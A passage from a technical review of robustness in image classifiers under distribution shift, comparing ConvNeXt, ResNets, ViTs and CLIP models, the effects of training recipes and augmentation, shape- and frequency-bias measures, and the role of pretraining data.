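Most of these test sets give one score per shift, so they can't show whether a ranking changes as the shift gets stronger. *CNS-Bench* covers 14 shifts, eight of style and six of weather, at increasing strengths. Its images come from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, with a small add-on trained for each combination of class and shift. Increasing the add-on's weight makes the same scene gradually snowier or more like a painting. An automatic filter then removed images that no longer showed the right object, which left about 192,000 images of 100 ImageNet classes.

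The main comparison tests the architectures without extra pretraining data, using supervised models of fairly similar size trained only on ImageNet. The relative error in the table is relative mCE applied to these shifts. It measures only the accuracy lost, so lower is better.

| Model | Relative error | Accuracy without shift (%) | Accuracy at the strongest shift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT3-B | 0.610 | 91 | 79 |
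| ConvNeXt-B | 0.686 | 93 | 79 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.790 | 89 | 73 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.926 | 87 | 69 |

DeiT3-B is more robust than ConvNeXt-B by relative error, and *CNS-Bench* concludes that modern transformers outperform modern convolutional networks at all severities. But ConvNeXt-B was more accurate at every severity except the strongest, where the two tied. Their average accuracy losses differ by about a point at the strongest shift and are equal, to the nearest point, at the weaker ones. DeiT3-B's robustness advantage is therefore small, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer it.

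Averaged over all the shifts, the ranking of the four models by accuracy hardly changed with severity. For individual shifts, the ranking by accuracy lost sometimes changed. With the painting style, ViT-B/16 lost less accuracy than the other models when the effect was weak but did worse when it was strong. DeiT3-B's failures on paintings increased gradually, while ConvNeXt-B's jumped at a medium strength. With the cartoon style, the ranking stayed the same at every strength. The choice of test strength could therefore change which model does best on paintings but not on cartoons.

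The largest gap between two models in the table is between DeiT3-B and ViT-B/16, which share an architecture and a training set. Pretraining ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-21k lowered its relative error to 0.722, but DeiT3-B reached 0.610 without that data. The benchmark is limited because its generated images may contain unintended changes and differ from real photographs even without a shift.

### ResNets and ViTs trained as CLIP models

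OpenAI trained both ResNet and ViT versions of CLIP on the same captioned images, which also holds the training data fixed, though in a different way. Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, tested seven of these models zero-shot in six application domains. For each domain, they had a language model choose plausible corruptions from a fixed list, such as rain for driving and clouds for satellite pictures. The table gives mCE relative to CLIP's ViT-L/14, which scores 1.00 by definition.

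| Domain | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1.25 | 1.27 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Food photographs | 1.52 | 1.48 | 1.51 | 1.25 |
| Manufacturing | 1.05 | 0.83 | 1.10 | 0.98 |
| Medical images | 1.64 | 1.61 | 1.32 | 1.38 |
| Facial expressions | 1.28 | 1.35 | 1.11 | 1.22 |
| Satellite images | 1.65 | 1.49 | 1.40 | 1.23 |

Under corruption, ViT-B/16 made fewer errors than ResNet-50 in all six domains and fewer than ResNet-101 in all but manufacturing. In that domain, ResNet-101 identified 77% of the uncorrupted industrial objects and ViT-B/16 only 65%, so ResNet-101's lower error under corruption partly reflects its higher clean accuracy. On medical images, ResNet-101 had the lowest relative error of all seven models, but it also had the lowest clean accuracy, at 63%, and so had less accuracy to lose.

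The ViTs' general lead is little evidence of how they compare with ConvNeXt. OpenAI's convolutional models are ordinary ResNets, which also lost to transformers in the small matched comparisons until researchers redesigned them. ConvNeXt includes several of the same changes, and in Vishniakov and colleagues' CLIP pair it performed about as well as the ViT on the ImageNet variants. Koddenbrock and colleagues did not test ConvNeXt, and the models they tested also differ in size and clean accuracy.

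Even among OpenAI's CLIP models, the type of network alone doesn't determine relative error on *CNS-Bench*. The ViT-B/16, a transformer, had a relative error of 0.230, far below the 0.587 of the convolutional ResNet-50, but the ViT-B/32, also a transformer, had 0.591. The benchmark's filter used CLIP to decide which pictures to keep, which may favour all of these models over others.

A test of embeddings, the vectors that a model produces for images, gives a similar result. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, edited each picture in nine ways, including compression, blur and changes of brightness, and measured how far its vector moved. If f(P(x,k)) is the vector of picture x after an edit P of strength k, their main measure is the radius of the smallest ball that contains the vectors for all strengths:

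$$R(x)=\min_{c}\max_{k}\big\|f(P(x,k))-c\big\|_2 .$$

A radius of 0 means that the edits don't move the vector. CLIP's ViT-B/16 had a smaller radius than its ResNet-50 for every edit on all three datasets, and ViT-L/14 had a smaller radius than ResNet-50x64, a much larger ResNet. The models in each pair were trained with the same method and are roughly similar in size, so comparing the families is reasonable.

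The study also covers DINOv2, Meta's models trained on 142 million unlabelled images, but only as ViTs, so those results can't separate the effects of convolution from those of attention. The ConvNeXts in the later DINOv3 family wouldn't separate them either, because they were distilled from a transformer.

A small radius is also weaker evidence than accuracy. A model that gave every picture the same vector would have a perfect radius of 0 but couldn't classify anything. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy falls roughly in line with increases in the radius, so the radius helps predict where a given model will fail, but a model with a smaller radius than another isn't necessarily more accurate.

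The last table lists which family led on each test and what the comparison held fixed.

| Study | Test | Which family led | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinto and colleagues | Four natural shifts, best model of each family | ConvNeXt | Pretraining and fine-tuning data |
| Pinto and colleagues | Four natural shifts, ConvNeXt-L against Swin-L | Neither | Data, size, clean accuracy within 0.5 points |
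| Pinto and colleagues | Calibration under shift, largest models | Swin | Data |
| Pinto and colleagues | Detecting unfamiliar images, largest models | ViT, by 0.6 points over ConvNeXt | Data |
| Vishniakov and colleagues | ImageNet variants | Neither on average | Data, size and clean accuracy within each pair |
| Vishniakov and colleagues | Synthetic scenes and half resolution, base size | ConvNeXt | Data, size and clean accuracy within each pair |
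| Vishniakov and colleagues | Calibration, base size | ConvNeXt if supervised, ViT if CLIP | Data, size and clean accuracy within each pair |
| *CNS-Bench* | Accuracy under generated shifts | ConvNeXt, tied with DeiT3 at the strongest | ImageNet-only training, similar size |
| *CNS-Bench* | Relative error under generated shifts | DeiT3 over ConvNeXt | ImageNet-only training, similar size |
| Koddenbrock and colleagues | Corruptions in six domains, ViT-B/16 against ResNet-50 | ViT in all six | CLIP training data |
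| Liu and colleagues | Movement of embeddings | ViT over ResNet | CLIP training method and data, roughly similar size |

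## One architecture trained in many ways

DeiT3-B and the older ViT-B/16 have the same architecture, yet they differed more on *CNS-Bench* than DeiT3-B and ConvNeXt-B did. Training matters at least as much for a ResNet-50. One combination of augmentations raised its accuracy on corrupted images by 18 points without raising clean accuracy. When ResNet-50 and a small transformer shared a training recipe, the gap between them was about 8 to 14 points. Two popular explanations for such gains are that the model relies more on shape than texture, or more on coarse than fine detail, but neither reliably predicts robustness across training methods.

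### Forty-eight versions of ResNet-50

For *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Paul Gavrikov and Janis Keuper tested 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training. They excluded models with even small changes to the architecture, such as a new activation function, and models trained on outside data. They also ran every test themselves with the same preprocessing, because some published scores came from incompatible setups. The models fall into seven groups:

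- one model with the original ResNet recipe;
- fifteen from a series of adversarial training runs, where the limit on the pixel changes ranges from zero (ordinary training) to very large;
- twelve with unusual augmentation, including AugMix and DeepAugment;
- ten with modern recipes, nine from the model library timm and one from torchvision, the image library of PyTorch;
- six with contrastive training, which first teaches the network without labels to give altered copies of a picture similar vectors, and then trains a last layer on the labels;
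- three trained on stylized images;
- one whose filters stayed at random values throughout training.

Clean accuracy ranged from 54.5% for one of the most strongly adversarially trained models to 80.3% for the torchvision recipe.

### How AugMix, DeepAugment and stylized images work

The method in *AugMix* (2019) combines simple edits, such as shifting a picture or reducing its number of colours. It applies several random chains of edits to copies of an image x and averages the results with random weights. It then blends the average with the original:

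$$\tilde{x}=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\,c_i(x),$$

where cᵢ is a chain of edits, the weights wᵢ are positive and sum to one, and m is between 0 and 1. Variety is important because networks can memorize a fixed set of edits and still fail on new ones. A single long chain would also give variety, but it soon makes the picture unrecognizable. Averaging several chains does less damage.

AugMix also changes the loss. The model classifies the original and two altered versions, which gives three sets of class probabilities, p₀, p₁ and p₂. If M is their average, the extra penalty is the Jensen-Shannon divergence

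$$\mathrm{JS}=\tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{j=0}^{2}\mathrm{KL}(p_j\,\|\,M),$$

where KL measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The penalty is zero if the edits leave the model's probabilities unchanged.

Hendrycks and colleagues introduced DeepAugment, which passes each training image through a network that outputs another image. They used one network built for image compression and another built for increasing resolution. DeepAugment randomly alters the network as it runs, for example by setting some weights to zero or reversing their sign, so the output shows the same object with unusual distortions. Each network produces one distorted copy of the training set, and the classifier trains on both copies and the clean images. Even untrained networks with random weights can produce useful distortions.

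Stylized training uses pictures like those in Stylized-ImageNet, which are made with style transfer. The texture changes but the label stays the same, so texture no longer predicts it and the classifier has to use shape. A classifier trained this way faces no distribution shift when tested on Stylized-ImageNet. Two such models scored about 91% on a 16-class version of it, compared with 37% for the original ResNet-50.

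### Robustness at equal clean accuracy

The table gives accuracy in percent for eleven of the 48 models. The last column shows accuracy under PGD, the step-by-step attack from the matched ResNet-50 and DeiT-S comparison, with a limit of only 0.5/255.

| Training | Clean | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Weak PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 76.2 | 63.1 | 0.0 | 41.1 | 36.2 | 24.1 | 18.4 |
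| AugMix | 77.5 | 65.4 | 3.7 | 50.8 | 41.0 | 28.5 | 31.0 |
| DeepAugment | 76.7 | 65.2 | 3.4 | 54.4 | 42.3 | 29.5 | 32.5 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 | 63.7 | 3.9 | 59.5 | 46.8 | 32.6 | 40.4 |
| Stylized images only | 60.2 | 48.6 | 2.4 | 39.8 | 40.2 | 30.1 | 12.3 |
| Stylized and ordinary images | 74.6 | 62.4 | 1.9 | 46.9 | 41.6 | 29.7 | 22.5 |
| DINO (contrastive group) | 75.3 | 62.7 | 5.2 | 39.6 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 13.3 |
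| timm A1 | 80.1 | 68.7 | 11.0 | 50.9 | 40.6 | 29.2 | 27.7 |
| torchvision V2 | 80.3 | 69.6 | 16.7 | 50.0 | 41.6 | 28.4 | 39.9 |
| Adversarial, limit 1/255 | 72.0 | 59.2 | 2.2 | 38.8 | 41.0 | 24.5 | 66.4 |
| Adversarial, limit 8/255 | 54.5 | 41.9 | 2.1 | 28.8 | 34.8 | 18.6 | 52.6 |

The model with a limit of zero in the adversarial series is a second ordinary ResNet-50, so comparing it with the original gives some idea of how much scores vary between training runs. The two differed by 0.3 points on clean images, 0.2 on ImageNet-C and 0.4 on ImageNet-R, so the larger differences in the table are unlikely to be chance. But on ImageNet-A the second model scored 1.9% and the original 0.03%, probably because the original's weights were used to filter that dataset. Gains on ImageNet-A therefore look slightly too large when measured from the original's near-zero score.

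The attack scores are the least reliable. The perturbation limit was an eighth of the common 4/255, and each attack step was four times the limit, so the search was coarse. A better attack could lower these accuracies.

Some models with almost the same clean accuracy differ greatly under shift. Each cell in this table gives the first model's score, then the second's.

| Pair | Clean | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | Weak PGD attack |
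|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original; DeepAugment and AugMix | 76.2; 75.8 | 63.1; 63.7 | 0.0; 3.9 | 41.1; 59.5 | 36.2; 46.8 | 18.4; 40.4 |
| AugMix; timm A3 | 77.5; 77.6 | 65.4; 65.0 | 3.7; 6.4 | 50.8; 41.0 | 41.0; 35.9 | 31.0; 23.3 |
| timm A1; timm A1H | 80.1; 80.1 | 68.7; 68.5 | 11.0; 15.2 | 50.9; 49.4 | 40.6; 41.0 | 27.7; 36.1 |

ImageNetV2 accuracy hardly differs within any pair, as the close fit of the ImageNetV2 line suggests. On the other tests, the better model depends on the shift. AugMix beats timm A3 by almost ten points on corruptions but does worse on ImageNet-A. The two timm models with equal clean accuracy score nearly the same on renditions but differ by more than eight points under attack.

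The ranking of training methods can also depend on which corruptions are tested. Gavrikov and Keuper used both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar, a set of ten corruptions chosen to look different from those in ImageNet-C. PixMix, which blends training pictures with abstract patterns, scored 53.0% on ImageNet-C and 59.5% on ImageNet-C-bar, while DeepAugment with AugMix scored 59.5% and 51.3%.

Training on stylized images alone lowered clean accuracy by 16 points. The model was still more accurate than the original by 4 points on renditions and 6 on sketches, so the benefit there was not just a smaller drop from a lower clean accuracy. On ImageNet-C, it retained 66% of its clean accuracy, compared with 54% for the original, but was still slightly less accurate. Mixing stylized and ordinary images kept most of the gains while reducing clean accuracy by only 1.6 points. Further fine-tuning on ordinary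 images raised clean accuracy to 76.7% but lowered ImageNet-C accuracy from 46.9% to 43.6%.

### The shifts that augmentation leaves unchanged

Hendrycks and colleagues tested these augmentations on shifts that do not alter texture. One dataset contains Google StreetView photographs of shopfronts, covering 20 business types. The training photographs come from the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019, and each test set changes the camera, the year or the country. The other dataset contains pictures of clothing, and its test sets change the garment's size, the viewpoint, the zoom or how much of the garment is hidden. Because one picture can show several garments, the clothing results are given as mean average precision, which measures how well a model ranks the correct labels. Higher scores are better throughout the table.

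| Test | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Style transfer | DeepAugment | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R accuracy (%) | 36.1 | 41.5 | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Shopfronts, same conditions (%) | 72.8 | 70.1 | 69.5 | 73.4 |
| Shopfronts, older camera (%) | 71.4 | 68.7 | 68.8 | 72.0 |
| Shopfronts, France (%) | 43.3 | 40.7 | 40.9 | 44.6 |
| Clothing, same conditions | 77.6 | 80.2 | 79.7 | 80.4 |
| Clothing, average of eight shifts | 55.1 | 57.1 | 56.3 | 57.3 |

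All three augmentations improved accuracy on renditions by 5 to 6 points. None of them much reduced the loss on French shopfronts, which was about 29 points for every model. DeepAugment and style transfer also lowered accuracy on shopfronts under the original conditions. On clothing, augmentation improved accuracy about as much with the shifts as without them, so the improvement looks like higher general accuracy.

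Augmentation also made little difference on ImageNet-A, but on 1,000 Flickr photographs with real blur, every method that had helped with ImageNet-C helped too. Hendrycks and colleagues take the blur result as evidence against a strict division between synthetic and natural shifts, and against the claim by Taori and colleagues that robustness to one does not carry over to the other.

The two results conflict less than that dispute suggests. Blurry photographs resemble some of the corruptions in ImageNet-C, and renditions have unfamiliar textures, which these augmentations also produce. DeepAugment with AugMix had no effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which consists of ordinary photographs. French shopfronts differ from North American ones in architecture and design, and editing the pixels of a North American shopfront is unlikely to imitate those differences. Hendrycks and colleagues offer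 a similar explanation for the shopfronts.

### Longer modern recipes

Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, retrained the unmodified ResNet-50 with newer optimizers and augmentation and a more demanding training setting. The network reached 80.4% clean accuracy without extra data or distillation, about four points above the original recipe. Any comparison that represents convolutional networks with the originally trained ResNet-50 therefore puts them at a large disadvantage.

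In Gavrikov and Keuper's tests, the timm A1 version of this recipe raised accuracy by 5.6 points on ImageNetV2, 9.8 on ImageNet-C and 4.4 on ImageNet-R. The ImageNetV2 gain is roughly what higher clean accuracy alone would bring, since clean accuracy rose by 0.23 on the logit scale and ImageNetV2 accuracy by 0.25. A1 did no better than AugMix on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, although AugMix has 2.6 points less clean accuracy. The timm A3 version improved on the original by 1.4 points on clean images but did not improve on ImageNet-C or ImageNet-R, so a recipe can raise clean accuracy without improving some kinds of robustness.

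These models also help show how much training alone can improve a ResNet-50's robustness, which the matched comparison of ResNet-50 and DeiT-S left open. On ImageNet-A, the torchvision recipe reached 16.7%, close to the 19% to 20% of a fully trained DeiT-S. On ImageNet-C, the best modern recipe reached 52.3%, below DeiT-S at about 57%, but DeepAugment with AugMix reached 59.5%. This comparison is rough because the ResNet scores include four extra corruption types. Even so, the results suggest that training can give an ordinary ResNet-50 much of the transformer's advantage on these two sets, though no single recipe in the study matched DeiT-S on both.

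Vision transformers depend even more on the training recipe. In *How to train your ViT?*, Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) varied the amount of data, augmentation, regularization, model size and computation. With more computation and the right augmentation and regularization, ViTs trained on the public ImageNet-21k matched or beat their counterparts trained on JFT, a dataset more than ten times larger. Augmentation thus compensated for having less data, but only with longer or larger training runs and a dataset that was already large.

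This result concerns general performance, so it does not show that augmentation can replace data for robustness. However, DeiT3-B's lead on *CNS-Bench* over a ViT-B/16 with extra pretraining data suggests that it might.

### Shape bias

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, argued that convolutional networks recognize objects by texture, whereas people use shape. In their best-known example, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified a picture of a cat with elephant skin as "Indian elephant" with a probability of 63.9%. The same architecture learned to use shape when they trained it on stylized images. They concluded that more shape bias makes a network more robust.

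Shape bias is the share of shape decisions among all decisions that match either cue. If a model names the shape of n_s pictures and the texture of n_t pictures, then

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}.$$

A model that classifies 30 pictures by shape and 70 by texture has a shape bias of 0.3. The measure ignores pictures where the model's answer matches neither. People average 0.96, and the original ResNet-50 has 0.21.

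Gavrikov and Keuper ranked the 48 models by shape bias and by each kind of accuracy, then compared the rankings. Models with more shape bias tended to have clearly lower accuracy on clean images and other ordinary photographs. The most accurate model, torchvision V2, has a shape bias of only 0.17. Among models without adversarial training, shape bias had a moderate positive correlation with accuracy on the sketch, rendition and stylized sets, which makes sense because their textures are unfamiliar. It had no such correlation with accuracy on the corruption sets and ImageNet-A.

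Individual models show that shape bias is a poor guide to corruption robustness. The model trained with DeepAugment and AugMix has a shape bias of 0.52 and scored 59.5% on ImageNet-C. A model trained on noisy images has nearly the same shape bias, 0.51, but scored 44.4%. Its clean accuracy is also 8.6 points lower, which may account for some of the gap. The model trained only on stylized images has the highest shape bias, 0.81, but scored below the original ResNet-50.

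As the perturbation limit in adversarial training rose from 0.5/255 to 8/255, shape bias rose steadily from 0.37 to 0.72, while accuracy under the weak attack rose from 65.1% to 66.4% and then fell to 52.6%. The best models in this series had a shape bias of about 0.5. A rank correlation cannot capture this rise and fall, so Gavrikov and Keuper also inspected the plots.

### Doubts about the shape-bias test

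More recent studies question whether shape bias measures the use of shape at all. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked people to identify both the shape and the texture in the standard test pictures. Participants recognized the shape 78% of the time and the texture only 42%. Shape bias is also a ratio, so it doesn't show how much a model recognizes. A model that names 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same 0.8 as one that names 80% and 20%.

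Another problem is that style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that removing the texture around the object raised the shape bias of ordinary models about as much as stylized training raised it on the standard pictures. The models had not changed, so a higher shape-bias score need not mean that a model has learned more about shape.

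In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one kind of information at a time from 800 pictures in 16 broad categories, instead of using conflicting cues, and measured the share of accuracy that remained. Cutting a picture into nine squares and shuffling them disrupts its overall shape, and using 36 squares also breaks up the shapes of parts. A smoothing filter that preserves edges removes much of the texture.

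| Share of accuracy retained (%) | 9 shuffled squares | 36 shuffled squares | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic recipe | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy when parts were broken up than when texture was smoothed, which is hard to reconcile with it relying mainly on texture. The modern training recipe more than doubled its score on the 36 squares, bringing it close to that of a ViT with over three times as many parameters.

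Part of that gain may come from familiarity, since modern training recipes often cut out or paste in pieces of images, which Burgert and colleagues acknowledge resembles their shuffling. They also selected most of the pictures by a ResNet-50's confidence, so the test covers easy cases. ResNet-50s trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on satellite and aerial images relied more on texture, so advice to increase shape bias may not suit every application.

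### Frequency bias

A Fourier transform splits an image into waves of different widths. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies carry fine texture and sharp edges. Gavrikov and Keuper define a model's low-frequency bias as the average share of clean accuracy it keeps when the picture contains only the lowest 10, 20, 30 or 40% of frequencies:

$$b_{\text{low}}=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{f\in\{10,20,30,40\}}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(\text{lowest } f\%)}{\mathrm{acc}(\text{clean})}.$$

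High-frequency bias is the same average, measured after a filter removes the low frequencies. The original ResNet-50 has a low-frequency bias of 0.63 and a high-frequency bias of 0.01.

Across all 48 models, low-frequency bias predicted only adversarial robustness, probably because attacks on ImageNet models mostly change high frequencies, so a model that depends on low ones is harder to fool. Among models without adversarial training, low-frequency bias also correlated moderately with accuracy on images with corruptions or changed styles. Some of this correlation is almost automatic, because removing high frequencies blurs an image and ImageNet-C contains several kinds of blur.

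More surprisingly, high-frequency bias had a moderate to strong positive correlation with every kind of accuracy except adversarial accuracy, where the correlation was negative. People can hardly recognize pictures filtered to keep only high frequencies, and even the best model classified only 9% of them correctly on average. Accuracy on the other tests rose at first with the share of these pictures a model recognized, then levelled off or fell. Gavrikov and Keuper warn that the models may be using accidental patterns in the dataset, although they think it unlikely that so many different test sets share the same patterns.

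A third measure, the critical band, is the range of frequencies in which added noise harms recognition. Models with a narrower band tended to be more accurate on clean and corrupted images and less accurate under attack, but the models with the narrowest bands were often not the best.

Two later studies support the view that frequency is only part of the explanation. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) compared networks guided by brain activity during training with networks pushed towards low frequencies. The networks pushed towards low frequencies shifted much further in that direction but gained less adversarial robustness, so the shift alone cannot explain the brain-guided networks' advantage.

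*FastDINOv2* (2025) trained a DINOv2 model on low-frequency images first and full images later. The model became more robust to fog, frost and changes in brightness or contrast, which mainly affect low frequencies, but more sensitive to noise, which affects high ones. An average over all corruptions could hide both changes.

### When architecture creates the correlation

Earlier studies found stronger links between these biases and robustness, often by comparing different architectures. Suppose several ResNets have a shape bias of about 0.2 and 40% accuracy on corrupted images, while several transformers have 0.4 and 55%. Shape bias and accuracy would correlate strongly across all the models even if shape bias made no difference within either family. Patch size or another design choice could affect both numbers. Gavrikov and Keuper removed this possibility by fixing the architecture, and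 found that many of the earlier correlations disappeared. Their smaller test of ViT-B/16 models, all trained only on ImageNet, agreed with the ResNet-50 results.

Kim and colleagues compared 32 ResNet-50s on the standard shape-bias test and found that models with more shape bias had lower clean accuracy. The relationship reversed when they kept the training method fixed and varied the architecture. They attribute the reversal to the test, and report that with their own images and measure, stronger shape preference goes with higher accuracy in both cases. But a real difference between architectures could produce the same reversal even with a perfect test. They also judged their measure partly by whether it showed the effects they expected from each training method, so its agreement with those expectations is weaker evidence for the measure.

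Their measure casts doubt on one of the stronger patterns among the 48 models. Adversarial training raised shape bias on the standard test more than methods designed to raise it, but had no significant effect on shape bias measured with the new pictures. The curve linking shape bias to adversarial robustness may therefore come from how adversarially trained models respond to stylized pictures.

Fixing the architecture does not remove every confounder either. Stronger adversarial training raises measured shape bias and lowers clean accuracy, so the two will correlate even if neither affects the other. A better test is to change shape bias and measure the effect on robustness. Mummadi and colleagues did this in 2021 with an augmentation that increased shape bias but did not improve robustness to common corruptions. Burgert and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that stylized images may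 help for reasons unrelated to shape, such as the variety they add to training.

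## Pretraining data and the robustness of CLIP

Augmentation can make a ResNet-50 better at recognizing drawings, but training on captioned web images can help more. A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix scored 32.6% on ImageNet-Sketch, with 75.8% clean accuracy. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2023) lists an OpenAI CLIP model that scored 42.3% on ImageNet-Sketch, with only 63.4% clean accuracy.

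In experiments, most of this advantage came from the images in CLIP's training data, including drawings and paintings, and little came from the captions. Pretraining helps when the shift is to unfamiliar styles, but it does little about misleading patterns in the data for the final task.

### The 2021 result and its possible causes

OpenAI reported in 2021 that zero-shot CLIP matched a supervised ResNet's accuracy on ImageNet and lost far less accuracy under natural distribution shifts. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) reported in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that accuracy fell on ImageNetV2 by 6 points for OpenAI's CLIP models and 12 points for most ImageNet models.

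OpenAI had already varied the architecture and size of its CLIP models and found that neither affected their robustness. Several other differences from an ordinary ImageNet classifier remained as possible causes:

- the number of training images, 400 million instead of 1.3 million;
- the variety of those images;
- the captions, which replace class labels during training;
- the text prompts, such as "a photo of a dog", that CLIP uses to classify images;
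- the contrastive loss;
- the lack of any training on ImageNet, whose peculiarities an ordinary classifier can learn;
- overlap with the test styles, since the web contains many sketches and paintings.

The contrastive loss works on a batch of B images and their captions. If vᵢ is the vector of image i and tᵢ the vector of its caption, the loss for that image is

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(v_i,t_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp\big(\cos(v_i,t_j)/\tau\big)},$$

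where cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction and τ is a learned constant. The loss is small when the image is much closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. A second term does the same for each caption against all the images.

### Captions against class labels

Fang and colleagues recovered the original text for part of ImageNet to separate the effect of captions from that of images. Many ImageNet photographs come from Flickr, and the team found titles, descriptions or tags for 463,622 of them. They trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder on this set, called ImageNet-Captions. They also trained a classifier with the same encoder architecture on the same images, using class labels instead of captions.

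On most natural shifts, both kinds of model followed the same trend line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Initializing with the text encoder from OpenAI's pretrained CLIP raised accuracy but added no effective robustness.

These models were weak, which limits the comparison. With the full Flickr text, CLIP reached 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch, and differences on sketches are hard to see at such low accuracy. When each caption contained only the class name in a fixed template, accuracy on ImageNet rose to 50.5%, close to the classifier's 48.7%, but robustness still did not improve.

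The second experiment used YFCC-15M, a set of 14.8 million captioned Flickr pictures. Training on this set does make CLIP more robust than ImageNet models. Fang and colleagues started with a ViT-B/16 trained on the pictures without their captions, using a contrastive method called SimCLR. They then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on 1.7 million of the pictures, which they labeled by searching the captions for ImageNet class names.

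This classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on all the captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two models had similar effective robustness. The classifier's labels still came from the captions, but it needed no language model.

Prompts and the contrastive loss did not explain CLIP's robustness advantage either. In over a hundred tests with different prompts, effective robustness rose only when accuracy fell, and the rise was about as large as mixing in random guesses would produce. Three contrastive methods that used only ImageNet images gave little or no effective robustness.

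Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution, or the kinds of images in the data, is the main cause of CLIP's robustness. Their evidence for ruling out the number of images is weaker, because it comes from the earlier experiments that only made datasets smaller.

ImageNet-Captions and YFCC-15M both come from Flickr, so they must differ in which pictures they include. ImageNet's makers looked for clear photographs of particular classes, while YFCC-15M contains whatever people uploaded with English text. A model trained on YFCC-15M may therefore be better prepared for unusual pictures. Some of its apparent robustness may also come from using ImageNet as the only reference, as Shi and colleagues did.

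The lack of ImageNet training explains only part of CLIP's robustness. When Crabbé and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP models on ImageNet, robustness fell but remained significant for almost every pretraining set. CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions typically kept less than half their ImageNet accuracy on the shifted sets, much like supervised ImageNet models.

Crabbé and colleagues also found that in most robust CLIP models, a few of the numbers in an image's vector are far larger than the rest. They measured this with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the numbers after rescaling them to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when there are extreme values. It was well above 3 in most robust CLIP models but close to 3 in models trained on ImageNet-Captions or ImageNet labels. The extreme values disappeared during fine-tuning, but much of the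 robustness remained, so they are at best a sign of robustness and not a requirement for it.

### Six sources of captioned pictures

If the source of the pictures affects robustness, some sources should give more robustness than others. *Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on six public collections and compared their effective robustness on four natural shifts.

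| Collection | Image-text pairs | Origin | Shifts on which it stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | 15 million | Flickr | none |
| LAION | 15 million, chosen at random | Web pages | ImageNet-R |
| Conceptual Captions | 12 million | Web pages | ImageNet-R |
| RedCaps | 12 million | Reddit | ObjectNet |
| Shutterstock | 15 million | Stock pictures | ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R |
| WIT | 5 million | Wikipedia | none |

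No collection was best on every shift, so "quality" in the paper's title depends on the shift. Shutterstock was the best source for sketches, but RedCaps was better for objects in unusual positions. On ImageNetV2, all six collections gave the same trend, so the choice of collection made no difference to effective robustness.

The team then mixed YFCC and LAION while keeping the total at 15 million pairs. With half from each, the trend on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch lay between the trends for the two sources alone. Changing the proportions moved the trend smoothly from one source's to the other's.

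Training on all 30 million pairs gave nearly the same trend as training on the equal mixture of 15 million. The full set contained as many LAION pictures as the LAION-only set, so a shortage of them cannot explain why its effective robustness was lower. The reason may be that YFCC pictures raise accuracy on ImageNet more than on sketches. A model trained on the mixture could then recognize more sketches than one trained only on LAION and still be closer to the baseline.

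Averaging the outputs of a YFCC model and a LAION model with equal weights also produced points on the trend of models trained on the mixture. Researchers can therefore estimate the effect of adding a new source without training on the combined data. If the shift is known in advance, the best single source gives the highest effective robustness, so a mixture is a compromise for when the shift is unknown.

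Differences between sources also appear with much larger datasets. Mayilvahanan and colleagues list two CLIP models with the same ViT-B/32 image encoder, one trained on OpenAI's 400 million pairs and the other on 413 million pairs from LAION.

| Training data | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ObjectNet (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 400 million | 63.4 | 56.0 | 44.1 | 42.3 | 69.2 | 31.4 |
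| LAION, 413 million | 62.9 | 55.1 | 43.9 | 49.4 | 73.5 | 21.6 |

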